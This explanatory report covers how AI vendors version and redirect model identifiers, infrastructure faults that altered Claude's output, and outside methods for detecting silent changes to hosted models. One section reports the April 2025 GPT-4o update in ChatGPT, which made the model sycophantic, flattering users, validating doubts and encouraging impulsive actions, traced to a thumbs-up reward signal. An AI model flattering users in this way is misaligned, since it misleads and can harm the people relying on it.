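Few developers seem to have looked at the field. MichaelAi had spent hours searching for a fault in their own code because they assumed the API would return an error for a model that was no longer available. In June, after Google's email about the end of 05-06, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025) asked what would happen to 03-25 and added, "We're using it." Unless the developer was on Vertex AI, they had been using the May version for weeks.

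Google fills in the field, so the field shows a redirect from one named version to another but would not show a change that Google made under the same label. Detecting such a change requires a comparison of outputs, like the one on Vertex AI.

Published results need the same precision. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (Jun 2025)* describes the May preview, which scored 141 on the organisation's composite index. A separate page for the June preview, which scored 146, has the same title. Similarly, Google's model card called the March version simply "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" until the 9 May update.

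### Whether a date is a promise

The software developer Simon Willison nearly missed the redirect. In *6th May 2025*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had rushed out a software update to support the new identifier before reading to the end of Google's announcement, where Kilpatrick mentioned the change. He objected that "a model ID with a clear date in it" should not suddenly lead to a new model. Developers on Google's forum made the same complaint at greater length. They had chosen a dated name because they thought it referred to a fixed version, and they had tested their prompts on that version. Some reported that their internal evaluations were now failing.

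The defence of the redirect is that Google had never promised to keep a preview unchanged. Its Vertex documentation offered previews "as is", with possibly limited support. Experimental models came with even weaker terms. A reply to Llarian in *Feedback on Experimental Gemini Versions* quoted Google's warning that it could turn them off without notice and that developers should not use them in production. Even a critic in *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* conceded that preview policy technically allowed Google to remove the March version.

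The quoted terms cover poor support and withdrawal but not substitution, which was that critic's main complaint. If Google had withdrawn the March version, requests for it would have failed, and the evaluator in the example would have had an incomplete test instead of a mixed one. For a company running a product, the redirect may have been better than an outage, especially since Kilpatrick said that the new version made fewer errors when calling outside functions. But Google could have offered automatic updates under an undated name, as it had in 2024 with aliases such as "gemini-1.5-pro-latest".

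Google replied in the forum thread after eight days. It thanked developers for their feedback on "dated model stability and versioning" and said it would take this into account. A product manager for the Gemini API replied more fully in another thread, *Massive Regression*, before the stable release in June. The manager said that Google launched previews to get early feedback and improve them quickly, and acknowledged that developers needed enough warning of changes. The manager also said that Google would give early notice of any switch and publish clear guidelines on the stability of its model names, but did not promise that a dated name would always lead to the same model.

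Google announced the next redirect about three weeks ahead, according to the dates in the changelog, but some users missed the notice. *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* reports that answers had become less detailed and more like those of the stable release, and a reply explained that Google had redirected the name. In February 2026 the company announced that it would shut down "gemini-3-pro-preview" on 9 March. On that day it recorded the model as shut down and pointed the name to "gemini-3.1-pro-preview", so the new model answered requests for the old one.

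## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google version their models

Developers objected to Google's 2025 redirect because they had taken the date in "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" as a promise that the name would always lead to the same model. By December 2026, the newest general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had no dates in their identifiers. The vendor's written rules, and how it applies them, determine whether a name such as "gpt-6.2-astra" or "claude-opus-5-5" always leads to the same model.

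| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent identifiers | gpt-6.2-astra, gpt-6.2-sol | claude-fable-5-2, claude-opus-5-5 | gemini-4-carbon, gemini-4-neon |
| Older identifiers with dates | gpt-5-2025-08-07 | claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | gemini-2.5-flash-preview-09-2025 |
| Aliases | gpt-5.6, chat-latest | claude-opus-4-5 (only for models before 4.6) | gemini-flash-latest |
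| Stated rule | Snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent | Weights and configuration stay fixed for each identifier | Stable models "usually don't change" |
| Minimum notice of retirement | 6 months; 3 months for specialised variants; as little as 2 weeks for previews | 60 days | 2 weeks for previews |
| Requests after the cut-off date | Fail | Fail | A newer model often answers |

### Identifiers without dates

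Anthropic's older model identifiers end in a snapshot date, as in "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929". Anthropic dropped the date with the Claude 4.6 generation, but according to its *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-6" is still a single fixed snapshot, not an alias that follows the latest release. Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, and it releases any update under a new one.

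After the change of format, some names look alike but work differently. On Anthropic's own API, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot. An evaluation program that checks for pinning by looking for eight digits at the end of the name would wrongly reject "claude-sonnet-4-6". The older aliases carried some risk because one version number could cover several snapshots. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists two retired snapshots of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dated 20 June and 22 October 2024, so a results table that gives only "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" is ambiguous.

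OpenAI has also moved toward snapshot names without dates, with less explanation. It still used a date for "gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17", a small model from March 2026. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, the default snapshot is "gpt-5.6-sol", and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* describes "gpt-5.6" as an alias for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, "gpt-6-astra". GPT-6.2 appears to follow the same pattern, since the 17 November entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* gives only "gpt-6.2-astra" and "gpt-6.2-sol", though a changelog entry need not list every snapshot.

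OpenAI tells developers that they can use snapshots to lock in a version and keep its performance and behaviour consistent. Taken literally, this is a broader promise than Anthropic's, which covers the weights and configuration. But OpenAI also uses "snapshot" for the model behind "chat-latest", a name it regularly moves to new models. Finding "gpt-6-astra" in a list of snapshots is therefore weaker evidence that the model behind the name won't change than Anthropic's explicit statement that an undated identifier stays fixed.

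Google's July 2026 documentation divided model identifiers into stable, preview, latest and experimental. A stable name, such as "gemini-3.5-flash", points to a specific model, and preview models come with at least two weeks' notice before deprecation. Names ending in "latest" point to a different model after each release, and experimental models may change or disappear. Google's cloud platform has its own aliases, which update automatically. In May 2026, Google listed "gemini-2.0-flash" there as an alias for the stable version "gemini-2.0-flash-001". For the 2.5 generation, the alias and the stable version were the same string, "gemini-2.5-pro", so an evaluator could not request the fixed version instead of the automatically updated one.

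### Aliases for the newest model

OpenAI's "chat-latest" alias gives developers access to the latest model in ChatGPT. OpenAI updated it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. OpenAI also changed its description of the alias, from the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT in June to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers in August. A published score for "chat-latest" with no test date could therefore refer to any of several models.

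OpenAI recommends its named models for products and offers "chat-latest" for trying out improvements. An evaluator can use the alias to track what ChatGPT users get over time, provided each result is dated. It is a poor choice for a benchmark roster, because it might change between two tests while another vendor's model stays the same.

Google's "latest" aliases can also move between preview and stable models. On 21 January 2026, Google switched "gemini-flash-latest" to a preview model, gemini-3-flash-preview, and on 19 May it moved the alias to the stable gemini-3.5-flash. In January it also pointed "gemini-pro-latest" to gemini-3-pro-preview. Google redirected that preview to gemini-3.1-pro-preview in March, so a request for "gemini-pro-latest" would then have passed through two redirects, unless Google had already moved the alias.

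### GPT-4o in ChatGPT, April 2025

People who test ChatGPT through its website or app have even less control, because they choose a product name and cannot pin a snapshot. In April 2025, the model's behaviour changed within days under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions.

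OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had seen that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, someone who selected GPT-4o could have used the old version, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and then the old one again. During the rollout and the rollback, two people using ChatGPT at the same moment may have had different versions.

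The update combined several training changes. In reinforcement learning, the developer rates a model's responses with reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

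Standard benchmarks would probably not have revealed the sycophancy. OpenAI's tests covered mathematics, coding and chat performance, and the results generally looked good. Most users who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. The scores gave little sign of a change that users noticed within days, whereas in the 2023 test of prime numbers GPT-4's score collapsed although its ability had probably changed little.

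OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but later promised to announce even small changes. An evaluator interpreting a test from the week of the rollback would need to know at least the date it was run, and preferably the hour. OpenAI described the update and rollback as changes to ChatGPT, and the dated GPT-4o snapshots on the API had their own identifiers.

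### What fixed weights leave out

Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model. The company tells developers that these can change, and that updates to them occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. If the model behind a previously stable identifier starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers an infrastructure update the most likely cause.

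Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains in unusual detail three faults that noticeably changed Claude's output in August and September 2025. The affected models all had dated identifiers, such as "claude-sonnet-4-20250514", so pinning a version did not protect evaluators from the faults.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The router sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
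| A faulty configuration produced out-of-place words and characters | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same faulty configuration | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | From 25 or 26 August; fixed on Haiku 3.5 in early September |

The routing fault initially sent 0.8% of ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing to handle up to a million tokens of text at once. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, made this far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, but the rollout across all platforms continued into the middle of the month.

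The share of misrouted requests also depended on the host. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, while on Google's Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Two evaluators testing the same snapshot through different hosts on 31 August could therefore have encountered the fault at very different rates.

A benchmark might miss such a fault. As with a run that spans a redirect, the expected score is a weighted average of the two systems' scores. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right, but only 60% when its requests go to the wrong servers. The expected score is 79.8% if 0.8% of requests are misrouted and 76.8% if 16% are. With GPQA Diamond's standard error of about 2.8 points, even the worst hour would be hard to distinguish from noise.

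Misrouting is more likely to affect tasks with many steps. If an agent makes 50 requests and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, there is a 33% chance that at least one is. In practice the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky". After one request in a conversation went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. This would have affected fewer conversations but done more damage in each. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the period had at least one message misrouted.

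The second fault came from a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, chips designed by Google. The error occasionally made the model give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. An evaluator could have found these mistakes by reading the replies, but a grader that looks only for the final letter of a multiple-choice answer would often have missed them.

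The third fault affected how the server chose each token. Before drawing a token at random, the server discards all but the most likely ones, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find these. A bug in the compiler, the software that translates code for the chips, sometimes made this method drop the most probable token. If only two tokens were in contention, with probabilities of 73% and 27%, losing the first would make the server always choose the second. The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

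Anthropic took weeks to find all the affected models. On 9 September, Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) quoted the company's status notice, which listed Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 for the third fault. Three days later, Anthropic found that the fault had also affected Opus 3 (*Model output quality*, 2025). The company's regular evaluations had not shown the problems that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The different mix of faults on each platform added to the confusion. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that other developers pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three kinds of hardware.

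Some users had suspected Anthropic of saving money by giving them a weaker model at busy times. Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The account of the faults is consistent with that denial, and it shows that quality can fall unintentionally while the model's name stays the same.

Evaluators can no longer repeat tests from that period on Anthropic's API because the company has retired all five models named in its account, beginning with Opus 3 in January 2026 and ending with Opus 4.1 in August.

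OpenAI had a similar problem a year later. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug in image encoding, which converts pictures into a form the models can process. The bug had made both models worse at understanding images, including the screenshots they rely on when operating a computer. OpenAI advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations.

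OpenAI kept the identifiers "gpt-6-sol" and "gpt-6-luna" when it fixed the image bug. Many people test a model in its first days, so the bug came at a bad time for image benchmarks. OpenAI did not publish the size of the effect or the hour of the fix, so image results from 25 September are uncertain. Text-only results should be comparable before and after the fix, since the announcement concerned only images. Leaving the bug in place would have kept the models consistent, but every later image test would then have measured a fault that OpenAI knew how to repair. A new identifier for the repaired version would have avoided both the uncertainty and the faulty tests.

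### Notice periods and shutdown dates

An old score is easier to check while the model is still available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, with exceptions for safety or legal compliance. Preview models may get only about two weeks. Anthropic gives at least 60 days for publicly released models. These dates matter most to evaluators in the winter of 2026–27:

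| Identifier | Date | What happens to requests | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | They fail | 61 days |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 1 December 2026 | gemini-3.8-flash answers | 29 days |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 and o3-2025-04-16 | 11 December 2026 | They fail | 6 months |
| gemini-4-argon | 15 December 2026 | gemini-4-carbon answers | 14 days |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 and gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | They fail | 3 months |
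| claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | 22 January 2027 | They fail | 60 days |
| gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 | 1 April 2027 | They fail | 6 months |

The smaller gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 and gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14 also shut down on 14 January. OpenAI announced these shutdowns on 14 October 2026, giving users three months' notice instead of the six months it promises for generally available models. Its list of shutdowns doesn't include a reason for the shorter notice. Evaluators should therefore check each model's shutdown date rather than rely on the six-month policy. This check is easy to automate because each model's entry in OpenAI's API can include a "shutdown_date".

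Google has begun to handle the end of a stable model differently. In December 2025, *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese version of its deprecations page, defined a shutdown as the point after which a model's endpoint no longer works. On 8 October 2026, Google announced that it was redirecting requests for two stable models to newer ones, from "gemini-3.7-flash" to gemini-3.8-flash and from "gemini-3.5-flash" to gemini-3.6-flash. It had released Gemini 3.7 Flash only eight weeks earlier.

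The next redirects affected more widely used models. Google said on 18 September that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice, but it deprecated two of them on 2 November. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, requests for gemini-2.5-pro have gone to gemini-3.8-flash, a model from the faster and cheaper Flash line, since 1 December. Google will start redirecting requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon on 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's general release. It told developers that existing software would keep working but that Carbon might use more tokens on complex tasks.

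An evaluator could have run three models from 2025, gpt-5-2025-08-07, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 and gemini-2.5-pro, through the vendors' own APIs until 30 November 2026. If the evaluator repeats the test on 5 December, GPT-5 still works, Claude returns an error, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. From 11 December, GPT-5 should fail as well. Unlike the errors, the redirect leaves no visible gap in the results, because a plausible score for Gemini 3.8 Flash appears in the row for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The redirected test may also fail, since Gemini 3.8 Flash no longer supports some of the older settings, and that failure would alert the evaluator.

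Anthropic's retirement dates do not apply to Claude on Amazon Bedrock or to the version Google manages on its cloud, so a model can remain available there after Anthropic retires it. Bedrock also uses different identifiers, such as "anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0" for Sonnet 4.5. Google's own two services appear to differ as well. On 16 November, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed "gemini-3.7-flash" and "gemini-3.5-flash" as supported models, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began routing both names elsewhere. The list does not prove that the old models were still being served, but the same name may have referred to different models on the two services, as in 2025.

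Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models takes them away from researchers who need them for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has given no date. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown. Most evaluators need to run any new questions on the old model before it is shut down. Afterward, they can regrade its saved answers to an old test or compare them with a new model's results, but they can't use them to determine how the old model would have done on a new benchmark.

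### What to record when the identifier has no date

When a snapshot's identifier contains a date, readers can at least tell which release the evaluator requested. Otherwise, the evaluator must record the time and time zone of each request, because a single date isn't precise enough if the model changes during the run.

The record should include both the identifier in the request and any model name in the response. For Gemini, the modelVersion field showed the 2025 redirect, and a mismatch between that field and the requested identifier would be the clearest sign of the routing that began in October 2026. The evaluator should also record the host and, where relevant, the region. On Bedrock, some Claude identifiers have a prefix, such as "global." or "us.", that selects a group of regions, so removing the prefix from a results table loses that information.

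Default settings differ between vendors. Reasoning effort defaults to medium for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and to high for Gemini 4 Neon. An evaluator who leaves the setting out would compare the two at different levels, and a later reader would have to know what each default was on the day of the test. The record should state the level used, even if it was the default.

Vendors are phasing out the temperature setting. OpenAI does not allow a custom temperature or return log probabilities for GPT-6 Astra. Google deprecated its sampling settings in July 2026, and Anthropic removed its own in the API version dated 21 October. Evaluators should also record the API version, because a request that sets the temperature can succeed under an older version and fail under the new one. They can also save the technical description that some vendors return for each model. Anthropic's *Models overview* explains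 how to look up a model's token limits and whether its thinking can be turned off.

Benchmarks of agents should record the endpoint and the vendor's tools as well as the model. OpenAI's newest models can call tools only through its Responses API. Automatic monitoring of GPT-6 Astra's agent work there can stop a conversation for review, and a task that ends this way should not count as an ordinary wrong answer. On 30 October, OpenAI also changed the default way its ready-made agent service shortens long conversations. An evaluator using the service would need to record that setting along with the model's name.

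The full replies are worth keeping because they may contain evidence that the score does not, such as the stray characters in Claude's answers. But a correct-looking reply would not have shown that it came from the wrong server. Anthropic published its detailed account of the routing fault on 17 September 2025, six weeks after the fault began. An evaluator who had tested Sonnet 4 in August could then check whether the fault might have affected the results, but only if they had recorded the host and time of each request.

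## Outside checks on whether pinned versions stay the same

Evaluators know about the 2025 faults in Claude because Anthropic published an account of them. When a vendor doesn't disclose a change, outsiders can detect it only through their own measurements. Two research teams have taken such measurements for months at a time, and their results seem to conflict. Ristea and Mavroudis found that OpenAI's dated snapshots each returned dozens of different backend labels. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in the output of any OpenAI-hosted model they tracked.

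### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces for text, returns a string called system_fingerprint with each response. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI describes the string as an identifier for the backend configuration that handled the request and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed. OpenAI does not publish what goes into the string, and the evaluator's request settings can also affect it.

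Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent one fixed prompt in batches of 100 requests, at temperature 0 and with a fixed seed, from a single account and IP address in the United States. They varied only the time of the requests, so the variation in the field came from OpenAI.

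| Name requested | Share of the most common value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

If the values have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, two responses picked at random have the same value with probability Σp², which cannot exceed the largest share. The largest share for gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is 10.2%, so an evaluator who compared two responses from different points in those months would have found a "change" about nine times in ten or more.

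An evaluator could still have used the field to work out which snapshot an alias pointed to. The gpt-4o alias shared 121 values with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or 94% of that snapshot's values, and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. That fits OpenAI's documentation, which said the alias pointed to the August snapshot. The gpt-4.1 alias shared 156 of its dated snapshot's 163 values.

A new value does not show that the answers changed. Ristea and Mavroudis compared the values, not the replies, and a configuration can change while the model stays the same. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimising its inference software, and said that the weights were unchanged. A new software build or a different group of machines could produce a new value without changing the output beyond rounding. A constant value would not prove that the answers stayed the same either,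 just as a constant modelVersion field from Google does not.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field is not a stable reference, and their counts support that. But the counts don't show whether the 129 configurations behind gpt-4o-2024-08-06 differed enough to change a benchmark score.

### How log probability tracking works

Chauvin and colleagues measured the output directly, using the log probabilities that some services return for the most likely next tokens. A log probability of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61%. These numbers can reveal a shift in the model's token probabilities even when the text of the reply stays the same.

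The evaluator sends the single letter "x" as a prompt and asks for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. Because of rounding and batching, the numbers vary a little between identical requests. The evaluator therefore sends the request N times on one occasion and N times on another. For every token i that appears in any response, the evaluator computes its average log probability on the first occasion, a_i, and on the second, b_i. A token missing from one response's list gets the lowest value on that list, since its true value cannot be higher. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all n tokens:

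S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|.

The evaluator then uses a permutation test to check whether S is larger than noise would produce. The evaluator pools all 2N responses, splits them at random into two new groups of N, recomputes S, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits whose S is at least as large as the original.

Suppose an evaluator collects four responses on Monday and four on Friday, and only two tokens ever appear:

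| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's responses | −0.50, −0.52, −0.48, −0.50 | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 |
| Friday's responses | −0.60, −0.58, −0.62, −0.60 | −1.00, −1.02, −0.98, −1.00 |
| Monday's average | −0.50 | −1.20 |
| Friday's average | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Absolute difference | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Here S = (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. There are 70 ways to split eight responses into two groups of four. Only the original split and the same split with the two days swapped give an S as large as 0.15, because every Monday value lies on one side of every Friday value. The p-value is 2/70, or 0.029, so the evaluator would conclude at the 5% level that something had changed. Token A was the most likely token on both days, so at temperature 0 all eight replies would have had the same text.

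### Accuracy and cost on known changes

Chauvin and colleagues first tried the method on models they had altered themselves. They took five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and made 58 variants of each. Some had a little extra training, some had random noise added to their weights, and some had a fraction of their weights removed. They compared log probability tracking with two text-only methods. One uses repeated answers to 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The other, Model Equality Testing, compares samples of longer replies.

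The accuracy figures below are the probability that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are for hourly monitoring of one model at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Accuracy (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
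| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so it is uncertain whether log probability tracking is more accurate overall, but the saving is clear, at a factor of more than 2,000. Log probability tracking was also better at finding small changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, while the algebra questions needed about 6% to be removed and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, a form of extra training that needs little compute and barely changes the weights.

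A check that looks at only one token of output can miss some changes. If a host made the model end its answers sooner at busy times, the first token might stay the same. A fault in how the server picks a token, like the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, might also leave the reported probabilities unchanged.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (each one model on one host) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They did not use the permutation test, which would produce about 440 false alarms per endpoint per year if run hourly at the 5% level.

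Instead they compared each set of 24 hourly responses with the 24 before it. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the listed tokens' probabilities rose or fell by a typical factor of 2.7. The shift from Monday to Friday in the example had an S of 0.15, far below the 1.0 threshold.

| Provider | Endpoints | Years of monitoring, all endpoints together | Suspected changes |
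|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Even when a model's weights are public, the host controls the serving stack and can load a different file. Chauvin and colleagues found the result notable because users might expect open-weight models to be more stable.

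The researchers had no independent record of when a provider had changed something. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. The 37 changes counted are therefore unconfirmed, and the count is incomplete. Two of them appeared on the free and paid versions of the same model, so they may not be separate events. In another case, on Chutes, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably because the host made a superficial change to how it converted tokens to text.

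### Many labels, steady output

Monitoring found no suspected changes in OpenAI's endpoints over 6.9 endpoint-years, which suggests that they change less often than average. At the rate across all providers, 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, about six would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be about 0.3%. The data are also compatible with a true rate for OpenAI of up to about 0.43 large changes per endpoint per year, or one every 28 months. Both calculations treat changes as independent, which overstates the evidence if several endpoints led to the same model.

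Both studies tested gpt-4o-2024-08-06. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change in it between June and December 2025, while Ristea and Mavroudis collected 129 labels for it the following spring. OpenAI may have run it more consistently in 2025, but both results could also be true of the same period. If requests rotate among many slightly different configurations, a day's average combines them. S then stays low as long as the mix stays about the same, even if the label changes from one request to the next.

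The threshold could also have missed real changes at OpenAI. Each comparison covered only two adjacent days, so a gradual shift over several weeks could have gone unnoticed, as could a fault in a small share of requests. Anthropic's routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests. At that rate, a set of 24 responses would usually contain no misrouted ones.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI's serving stack varied constantly, but that its pinned models showed no large, abrupt change in first-token behaviour while Chauvin and colleagues monitored them. Neither team measured whether a model's output depended on the fingerprint. An evaluator could do so by requesting log probabilities and fingerprints together, then testing whether the log probabilities differ between fingerprints. Three of the four dated snapshots in the fingerprint study shut down in January 2027, so there is little time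 left to test them.

The hosts of a closed model can also differ. Chauvin and colleagues detected a change in gpt-4o on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in the second half of 2025. Azure's endpoint had an undated name, so the change may have been a planned move to another snapshot.

### A vanished effect in June 2026

A paper from June 2026 claimed to have detected an unannounced update of gpt-4o-2024-08-06. It studied agents that choose among 11 ways of approaching a problem, such as working step by step or drawing analogies, and that adapt to scores from a judge model. It aimed to detect agents whose preferences collapse toward whatever the judge favours. The average of its main measure, a "coupling coefficient", ranged from 0.00 to 1.18 across eight experimental conditions.

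Eight runs in May with GPT-4o as the judge showed strong coupling, but eight more in June showed almost none, which reversed the study's conclusion. The paper attributed the difference to drift in GPT-4o and presented it as its most informative result.

Luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference, even with so few runs. If every May run scored higher than every June run, the probability of so clean a separation by chance, in either direction, would be 2 in 12,870, where 12,870 is the number of ways to divide 16 runs into two groups of eight. But this calculation shows only that the two batches differed. Anything that changed between May and June could have caused the difference, and adding runs to each batch would not identify the cause, because the study would still have only one batch from each month.

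The executor model, which carried out the tasks, could have changed instead of the judge, since the study reached its models through public APIs. The prompts, the code that read the judge's scores, or a software library could also have differed between the batches. A third batch of eight GPT-4o runs, with a modified setting for how the agents learned, also showed almost no coupling. The paper acknowledges that these runs coincided with the supposed update, so they can't separate the effect of the setting from that of the date.

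Near-zero coupling was also common where the paper did not allege an update. It appeared in 30 runs with qwen-plus as the judge and 30 runs with DeepSeek's model judging itself, but Qwen3.7-plus and GPT-4o-mini produced strong coupling. An effect that depends this much on the conditions could disappear for many reasons. The experiment is also a feedback loop. Each score influences the agent's next choice, so a small difference early in a run can grow. Ordinary variation in the serving stack might therefore have a large effect even if the model was not updated.

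The requests may instead never have reached OpenAI's model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from three unofficial resellers that claimed to offer well-known models, and 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The June paper describes its endpoints as publicly accessible, which leaves it unclear whether its GPT-4o requests went directly to OpenAI. If they went through a reseller, the reseller could have substituted another model, which would explain the result equally well.

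Outside evidence neither confirms the update nor rules it out. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for gpt-4o-2024-08-06 in May or June 2026, but a silent update would not appear there. The log probability study tracked that snapshot only until December 2025, and the fingerprint study stopped on 10 May.

The researchers could have settled much of this by saving the exact text they sent to the judge in May, sending it again in June and comparing the scores. This control would have held the executor, the prompts and the feedback loop constant. The paper's roughly 26,000 calls cost about $44, so a thousand repeated judgements would have cost less than $2. Saving log probabilities in both months would have added a second check. Without such a control, the paper supports its broader warning that results from a single judge at a single time are fragile, but it does not establish that OpenAI changed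 a pinned model.

### Checks that need only text

Newer models allow fewer of these checks. GPT-6 Astra does not return log probabilities. Ristea and Mavroudis report that OpenAI has deprecated system_fingerprint and that its newer Responses API does not return it. Even in 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could get log probabilities from only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, which gives access to many hosts.

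*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, removes the need for log probabilities. Its method is to find prompts for which a model gives two first tokens almost equal probability. At a low temperature, the output on such a prompt is extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. Suppose the two tokens are tied and an update raises one token's score by 0.01. At temperature 1, the split moves from 50/50 to 50.2/49.8, which would go unnoticed. At temperature 0.001, the favoured token's probability rises to more than 99.99%.

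Their method, B3IT, finds these prompts by sending many short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference. Each later check needs only three answers per prompt. An unchanged model that is evenly split between two answers to a prompt will give the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time, but the chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

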